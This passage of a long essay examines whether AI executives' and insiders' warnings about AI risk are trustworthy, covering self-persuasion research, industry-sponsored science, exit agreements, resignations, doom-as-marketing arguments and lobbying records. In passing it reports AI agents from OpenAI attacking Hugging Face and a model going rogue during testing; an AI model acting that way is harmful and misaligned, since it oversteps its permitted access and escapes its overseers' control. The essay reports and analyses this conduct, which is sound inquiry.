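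People's sense of what is fair also shifts toward the side they argue. In an earlier experiment with 160 participants, which Schwardmann and colleagues tabulate, people arguing for the plaintiff put a fair settlement $17,710 higher than people arguing for the defendant.

A 1995 experiment with 94 participants varied whether people learned their roles before or after reading the case papers. Pairs who learned their roles first disagreed more, by about one standard deviation, both on what was fair and on what the judge would do. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found effects about half as large. The effect of timing suggests that the bias arises during reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that people evaluate information selectively. On this account, two people who read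 the same documents end up with different evidence in mind, so they can disagree without either of them lying.

Telling participants about the bias didn't help. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were not. But when Babcock and colleagues asked 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case, the average gap fell to $4,676 and all but one pair settled. This suggests that admitting a financial interest may not make an AI company executive any less biased, though working through the best reasons they could be wrong may well do so.

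### Sponsored research on drugs

These experiments lasted hours or days. Medicine has a longer record of how funding is related to findings, though sponsorship wasn't randomly assigned. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second.

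Sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment), so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the difference. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate" such biases. The gap has not obviously closed since. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

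Some of this could be selection, since a company that has already dropped its weak drugs will get more good results from the rest. But selection wouldn't explain why, in the Cochrane review, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did. Animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins show a similar mismatch. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without industry money than in sponsored ones. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, against 21 of the 28 others, though chance could just about explain that difference. An AI company's test scores could likewise be accurate while its chief executive overstates what they mean.

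### Industry money in AI research

Companies take part in a large share of published AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg found at least one company author on 28% of 58,687 papers about language processing from 2000 to 2024, and on more than a third of those from 2024. But at five AI conferences, the share of papers with company authors peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

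Company papers don't look careless. They used to share their code less often than academic papers did, but since 2018 they have generally documented their work more fully. They also admit to most kinds of weakness about as often. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, used a language model to sort what researchers had written in the "Limitations" sections of 16,067 papers. Among papers whose authors all worked for large companies, 56.6% admitted to a limited scope, compared with 63.6% of papers with no such authors. The other differences they highlight could easily be chance, and company papers were, if anything, slightly more likely to admit to disappointing results. The difference in scope may not be bias either, because companies can afford to test more models. (Three of the six researchers work at Google.)

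This is only partly reassuring, because in the drug studies good methods went along with slanted conclusions. Researchers exposed that problem in medicine by comparing how favourable companies' findings were to their own products, and neither of these two studies of AI papers makes that comparison.

Industry may have more influence over which questions researchers ask. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They found that 49% of the papers involved recent funding, collaboration or employment covered by the journals' disclosure rules, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20%. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The researchers can't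 show that the money caused this pattern. It could again be selection, because companies may have funded people who were already interested in users' behaviour.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) also give an example of how choices about method can favour a company. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it up to one time in ten. A collaboration on the 2020 American election used a stricter standard, under which a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform was not significant, though it would have been under the looser one. Both standards are defensible, and a researcher could choose either in good faith.

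Readers often don't know about interests like these, so they can't allow for them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a proposal on AI policy didn't disclose business affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

### From debaters to chief executives

An AI executive's job could change their beliefs less than debating changes a debater's, or more. Executives choose their side, and many held their main beliefs before there was a company to profit from them. The job can't have created a belief that led someone to found the company. But debaters argue for an hour and then switch topics, while executives may argue for the same position for ten years, among colleagues who share it and with a fortune at stake. No experiment has measured the effect of this, which might grow with repetition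 or level off quickly.

The effect in the debates was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a reason not to overestimate how much a job changes beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that it was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps partly because journals prefer striking results. Executives give dates for AGI about two decades earlier than the typical expert does. An effect as small as the one in the debates probably couldn't produce most of that gap, so selection is more likely to be the main cause, unless years in the job multiply the effect.

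Executives also have to satisfy investors, customers and worried researchers, whereas a debater's role rewards one conclusion. If self-persuasion is at work, it should favour beliefs that suit all of these groups at once. The belief that AI could kill everyone is awkward for customers, but it is much more comfortable when combined with the belief that the executive's own company should therefore be the one to build it.

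Häggström notes that Altman and Amodei have both spoken openly about the risk of extinction, so ignorance can't be why they continue. He thinks likelier reasons include a company's belief that humanity needs it to get there first and a culture of "we can handle it", though he admits that he is speculating about other people's minds. Still, a listener should suspect these beliefs most, because nearly everything in an executive's working life rewards them. They are also hard to test, and Murrie and colleagues found the most bias where the most was left to judgement. A claim about a model's score on a public test leaves much less to judgement.

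Self-persuasion is the hardest of the four explanations for a listener to deal with, because the usual checks on a speaker test for lying. A journalist can compare an executive's public and private statements, ask former colleagues, or look at how the executive invests their own money. These checks may expose an executive who is speaking strategically, but a self-persuaded one will pass them all and may be more convincing than someone with better evidence and more doubts.

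Sincerity therefore rules out lying but not much else. Jacob Coxon may be right that the people building AI sincerely fear it. But they could fear it because they have seen alarming evidence, because they were always afraid, or because they talked themselves into it, and only the first would give an outsider a new reason to share the fear. The plaintiffs and defendants in the bargaining experiment were sincere enough to stake money or grades on their guesses about the judge, and their guesses were still more than $20,000 apart.

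## Do people say something different once they leave?

People who leave AI companies have mostly gone on saying the same things about AI, but they speak more frankly about the company, especially about how carefully it works and what it prefers not to publish. The evidence is a handful of cases that made the news, so it can't show how people typically behave after leaving.

### What a resignation can test

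A resignation is a rough natural experiment because it changes who employs a researcher, if anyone, without changing what they know. If what they say changes at once, neither selection nor information can easily explain it. Most likely, they had been holding back, out of caution or because of a contract. Self-persuasion would probably fade more slowly, since debaters who had talked themselves into a position still held most of it the next day.

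Comparing what people say before and after they leave is difficult because they choose when to leave. Someone may resign because they have become frightened of AI, in which case the new opinion caused the departure rather than the reverse. Others leave over something unrelated to AI's progress. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned on "principle" over its partnership with the Defense Department, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

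News coverage also favours people who leave angry. In February 2026 Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted friendly farewells, though Tech Brew (2026) reported that Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. Ba predicted that 2026 would be the "most consequential" year yet for the human species, which he could also have said while he worked there.

Leaving doesn't always end a person's financial interest. Staff may keep shares in the old company, and many join a competitor. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Later that month he joined Anthropic, which benefits when people think OpenAI is careless.

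Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 has no first-hand knowledge of the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Even people with recent knowledge can be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself out of control, which did not happen in that time.

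### What staff are free to say

Employees of AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal secrets such as training methods and usually outlast the job. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, even criticism based only on public facts. Companies can enforce either kind of agreement through pay. Researchers receive much of their pay as shares or similar units that vest, or become their own, after a set period. If a contract lets the company cancel these after they vest, a former employee who speaks out could lose years of earnings.

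OpenAI's contracts contained such a threat until May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in its governance division, resigned that spring after gradually losing trust in its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. The company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected this to cost him his vested equity, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

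Piper (2024) made these terms public in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Piper had seen the exit agreement and wrote that it banned former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives" (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical was contented or had signed away the right to complain.

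Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and wrote that he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts that within days Vox obtained documents bearing his signature and those of other senior executives. The signature makes his denial harder to accept on his word alone, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

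Business Insider reported that the language had been standard since 2019. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. OpenAI had also given some departing employees seven days to sign, and had pushed back when at least two asked for more time.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. In the same memo, reported by NBC Los Angeles, the company apologised and said the old language didn't reflect its values. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. OpenAI says nobody ever lost equity under the clause, but a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never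 carries it out.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared were legal.

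The signatories revealed little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter. He said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That may be true, but people with nothing more to reveal would also have said no more, so their silence shouldn't count for or against them.

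Some of what they asked for has since become law. SB 53, the California act that Anthropic endorsed, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and managers, but not posts on X. It also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who trained models, would probably fall outside it.

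The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes to the press, for instance after the authorities fail to act. Neither law offers much help to an employee who thinks the whole race is reckless but has no breach or specific danger to report.

### Before and after

While he still worked at Google, Geoffrey Hinton stopped believing that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He told the New York Times about this change of mind when he left in May 2023, aged 75. He then wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He felt freer to speak after leaving, but about an opinion he already held. He has kept to it since, and in October 2026 he joined some 400 scientists in calling for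 an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

Yann LeCun's view of large language models didn't change when he left Meta at the end of 2025. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he had argued for years that they would not lead to human-level intelligence, while the company spent billions of dollars on them. He still argues this, now as the founder of a start-up that is building an alternative.

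After leaving, though, LeCun disclosed something he had not said publicly before. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that the test results for Llama 4, a model Meta had released the previous April, were "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun hadn't led that team, and he now competes with Meta for money and researchers. But his account fits what outsiders had already noticed about a popular public ranking, where the version Meta entered was not the one it released.

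WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, partly because the company had grown reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy. One was Tom Cunningham, who had reviewed forecasts of AI and growth. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. The Greek Courier (2025), a blog, read his complaint as a warning that research and lobbying were becoming hard to tell apart. The dispute was about what they could publish, and there is no sign that anyone's economic forecast changed when they left.

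Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint more than a year earlier. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Two complaints from different teams are better evidence than one, although both came from people unhappy enough to leave. If the complaints are right, OpenAI's publications may be accurate but one-sided, because they leave out unwelcome findings.

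Coxon wasn't a public figure before he resigned from Anthropic, so there is little to compare his warning with. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". However, he still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before.

Coxon's criticism was narrower than the headlines implied. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that competition would force it to cut corners later. As Stanciuc points out, he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Coxon was better placed than most people to judge where the race is heading, but his judgement is a forecast rather than a disclosure of inside information.

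David Robinson's statements before and after he left OpenAI are easier to compare, because he used to write for the company. He spent three and a half years there and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. He thought his former colleagues were clever and well-meaning, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. A week later he told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

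All of this could be consistent with his reports. Each one described the tests and safeguards for a particular model, and someone could write twelve accurate reports while thinking that the company launched too often. His own explanation is that circumstances changed. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that each failure matters more as the models become more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. So his opinion may well have hardened during 2026, and leaving let him publish it.

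OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that same week because it had failed safety tests. That supports the company's reply, but it also fits Robinson's description of a company that finds its problems by running into them.

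### Critics who stay

Current Anthropic employees don't sound much calmer about extinction than those who have left, as they should if fear for their jobs kept them from talking about it. Within hours of Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, stressing that this was his personal estimate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, though this is his impression and no survey has tested it.

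Coxon and Hubinger differ in their views of the company. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Perhaps employees avoid blaming their employer, or come to excuse it. Or perhaps people who think well of the company stay and the others leave, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody held back.

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton vouches for Hubinger's sincerity, pointing out that Hubinger worked on these problems long before anyone could make money from language models. So the job probably didn't create Hubinger's fear, but much of that fear also doesn't come from new evidence inside Anthropic.

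Employees at other companies may not be as free to speak publicly as Hubinger is. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, and it loses less than a competitor might when one of them voices that worry in public. Its tolerance of warnings about extinction also doesn't show how it would treat an employee who publicly accused its managers of negligence.

In an open letter of 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings through "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing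 work he loved. He was a university professor at the time, so this kind of self-persuasion doesn't require a salary from an AI company.

Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Benton says many of his former colleagues also feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon called the mood "almost resignation", with people accepting the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

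The argument for staying depends on whether safety staff can change what their company does, and OpenAI's history is discouraging. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then dissolved the team in May 2024. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had lost or disbanded two more safety teams by February 2026. But someone inside OpenAI ran the tests that stopped a launch in the autumn of 2026, which an outsider could not have done.

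This choice also affects outsiders. If everyone who worries about safety took Bengio's advice and left, the public would hear informed criticism at first, but the critics' knowledge would go out of date. The people still inside would be those who worry least, so their agreement would be weak evidence about the danger. Benton already thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, which is partly why he joined METR to examine companies from outside.

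### Critics have interests too

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded, which is trying to build AI that people can safely control. In his letter he said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work and that he planned to raise billions more. He told the researchers he was urging to resign that LawZero lacked time "and people like you". He therefore stood to gain staff if they believed his case against the companies, though that case could still be entirely right.

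Other critics have something to gain too. Benton's new employer exists to assess AI companies, so it will have more work if the public demands independent checks. Campaign groups raise money from people who are afraid of AI. University researchers compete with companies for students, computers and prestige, which may give them a reason to dismiss a company's claims as salesmanship. Leavers can also gain an audience. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned.

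Journalists need readers, and a researcher who quits over fears that AI could end the world attracts more of them than one who quits for family reasons. But some outlets also have a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, which makes it harder to dismiss their critical coverage as self-interested. The Atlantic, which published Robinson's attack on OpenAI, signed a licensing deal with the company in 2024, and so did the owner of Vox, less than two weeks after Piper's first report.

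These interests are mostly smaller than those of an executive with shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but even a small interest can bias someone who is sure they are on the right side. Bias matters least when the critic produces evidence others can check. Kokotajlo, Altman and Vox all had something to gain in May 2024, but OpenAI's own documents settled most of the argument without anyone having to trust any of the three.

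## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Warnings of catastrophe can help an AI company sell its products and shares, but the companies haven't acted as if they relied on warnings to sell either. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic softened their warnings about jobs as their companies' planned share sales approached, and a few months later they gave their strongest warnings yet about losing control of AI. Most large AI companies have also lobbied against laws meant to reduce the dangers some of their leaders describe, though Anthropic is a partial exception.

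### The case that they are

A warning of catastrophe can advertise the product, because a technology that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He argues that AI costs so much that it will pay off only if people let it into every part of their lives, and that they won't do so for a merely competent tool. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying and accepts that the risks may be real.

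Warnings about the future may also distract people from harm in the present. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. The fullest version of this argument is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* by Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He writes that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He says AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about disasters that haven't happened.

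Kayser-Bril's main example is from 2023, when politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the statement's words and praising voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

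Regulation may benefit the largest companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and safety tests. The former American diplomat James Andrew Lewis told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). A rule that slows every company equally could also help the leading company by keeping it ahead.

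None of this requires a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably just noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

### The case that they are not

The warnings predate the companies. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and others had been saying so for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, respond to the marketing argument on the book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They say they warned Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI would probably increase the danger, and advised Dario Amodei against building ever larger systems before he joined OpenAI. They also point to worried people with no AI product to sell, including Lina Khan,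 who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15% in 2023, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, but they want the race to build superintelligence to stop, so they have no reason to promote the companies' products. Their history shows that the companies didn't invent the fear of catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why executives repeat it now. A company can adopt someone else's warning when it becomes useful.

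In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for signs that the wider industry finds the warnings useful. If talk of extinction were good for business, the companies that profit most from AI should talk about it a lot. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm who had explicitly said that AI threatens human existence.

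The others mostly played the danger down. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, and it had become about eight times more valuable in two years. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Sundar Pichai of Google and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, were partial exceptions. Pichai said humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, and Scott signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

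This is good evidence against an industry-wide strategy, but weaker evidence about the frontier companies. Nvidia and Amazon could sell chips and computing power without persuading anyone that AI was about to surpass people. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to put billions of dollars into products that barely existed, so warnings that made AI sound powerful may have helped them more. Lovely replies that if AI companies ever needed fear to attract investors and engineers, they no longer do.

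Kayser-Bril's comparison with other industries also helps the defence more than he intends. Tobacco companies questioned the evidence of harm, and he says nuclear energy companies always minimised the risk of disaster, presumably because admitting danger was bad for business. If AI companies face similar pressures, they may be speaking frankly about danger simply because they are worried. A critic can reply that danger makes AI sound capable but didn't make cigarettes more appealing. Arms manufacturers might be a closer comparison, since a weapon's capacity for harm is part of its appeal to buyers.

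Warnings can also turn the public against AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who told people that AI might replace them or worse, and who now seem baffled that the public believed them. Serazio, too, calls AI deeply unpopular. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of helping people start businesses. So companies seem to choose reassurance when they advertise to the public. But a warning that would put off consumers may still impress investors.

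### Do the warnings follow the money?

If executives use warnings to raise money, we would expect more warnings when their companies need money. If warnings scare off buyers, we would expect executives to soften them before a stock-market listing. These predictions are hard to test because frontier companies raise money so often that almost any speech comes shortly before a deal. But Altman and Amodei have changed their tone enough that we can compare the changes with what their companies were doing at the time.

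Lovely found that Altman and Amodei both sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great". His September 2024 blog post about the future didn't mention extinction. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he had also left it out of the concerns he listed for Congress in 2023, which included privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on the benefits of AI in October 2024, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". If their warnings were marketing, both men should have sounded gloomier as their companies grew, unless fear is mainly useful to a young company.

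Amodei's tone has since changed more than once. In January 2026 he published an essay on how AI would test humanity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In 2025 Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. By May 2026 he sounded calmer about jobs, saying that if AI automated 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive.

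Altman changed his message in the same month. On 26 May he told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and was delighted about it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing six days later. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) also linked the softer tone to the listings and to growing consumer hostility.

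Altman at least had a better reason to change his mind. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no significant change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people stayed unemployed, among jobs highly exposed to AI. But the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had removed a net 16,000 jobs a month over the past year.

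The figures explain Amodei's change less well, because his five-year forecast still had about four years left. In June he wrote that he had wanted to help policymakers prepare, not to be a prophet of doom, and that lasting unemployment was still a risk. He changed his emphasis without retracting the warning, which is what one would expect from someone thinking about a new audience.

Warnings of catastrophe became louder as Anthropic's listing approached. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, people widely expected the company to list its shares the following month, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. It was considering raising as much as $100 billion. Altman endorsed a slower pace the same weekend, but said that listing OpenAI now would be "ill-advised", which put its share sale off until at least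 2027. That delay suggests he wasn't using the warning to sell shares.

The prediction that warnings soften before a listing therefore held for jobs but not for catastrophe. One possible reason is that voters and customers' employees can easily imagine losing their jobs to a product that works as advertised, whereas a company can blame a catastrophe on reckless competitors. But recent events explain the September warnings at least as well. Amodei said he had been convinced by AI's much faster progress since the summer and by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His essay also came four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which Anthropic presumably didn't time around its listing.

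The attack also weakens the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present problems. In 2023 the executives were mostly describing systems that didn't exist. By September 2026 Amodei could point to an attack that had already happened, though he was still guessing how much worse the next one might be.

Share prices are a more direct test, and they fell on the first trading day after the essay. The Nasdaq lost 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, cites CNBC for falls of more than 6% for the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and 10% for SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors.

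These falls don't show that talk of danger alone puts investors off. Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, which would reduce chipmakers' sales even if AI were safe. SoftBank's shareholders had also just learned that they would have to wait longer for OpenAI's listing.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told CNBC that investors wouldn't necessarily mind the calls for a slowdown, because the companies weren't saying they would stop training models or buying computing power. Randall reports that Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of computing deals in the 11 months to August.

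Anthropic's own share sale suggests Luria was right. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the company and existing shareholders expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Buyers took 980 million at $83. The sale broke the fundraising record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Two months of alarm hadn't frightened buyers away. It is harder to say whether the alarm attracted any, because Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion to more than $65 billion in the first seven months of the year, and growth like that would attract investors without any warnings.

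### What the companies lobbied for

Executives who want regulation should support at least some of the bills that would provide it. Readers can check whether they do in two records from 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* and a post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*. Both come from critics of the industry. The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the post accuses several companies of deception. The records are more reliable on which position a company took than on why.

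The table shows where four companies stood. SB 1047 and SB 53 are the California safety bills of 2024 and 2025, and the RAISE Act is a similar bill from New York. The last row is about preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No known lobbying against it | Lobbied to weaken it | Lobbied to weaken it | Lobbied to weaken it |
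| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Disputed | Opposed through a trade group | Mild approval after it passed the legislature |
| RAISE Act | Policy chief critical | No recorded stance | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups |
| Preemption (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Supported, with light federal rules | Supported |

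OpenAI has the widest gap between its public warnings and its lobbying. In 2023 Altman said the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us", and he signed the statement on extinction. That year OpenAI lobbied European officials to exempt models such as GPT-4 from strict duties unless somebody adapted them for a specific use. A year later it opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way of shutting models down, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The Nation (2024) called the industry's resistance "a real mask-off moment". OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage.

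People who fear AI can still think a particular bill is badly written, so opposing one bill shows little. OpenAI's record over several bills is better evidence, although critics disagree about its position on SB 53. The Future of Life Institute lists the company as having no public stance, while the LessWrong post says it was opposed. OpenAI had written to California's governor, urging the state to align its rules with federal and international ones instead of adding its own. The New Republic reports that after SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked the state to treat it as compliant because it had signed a voluntary European code. That code asks companies to publish safety documents only where necessary, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish some.

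Google's position is harder to interpret because Demis Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement, runs Google DeepMind but not Google's lobbying. Meta has been the most consistent of the four, since Mark Zuckerberg has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover and the company has lobbied accordingly.

Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in a post calling it "a tough call" that would upset some people (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations*, 2025). His support was consistent with what he had said about AI for years.

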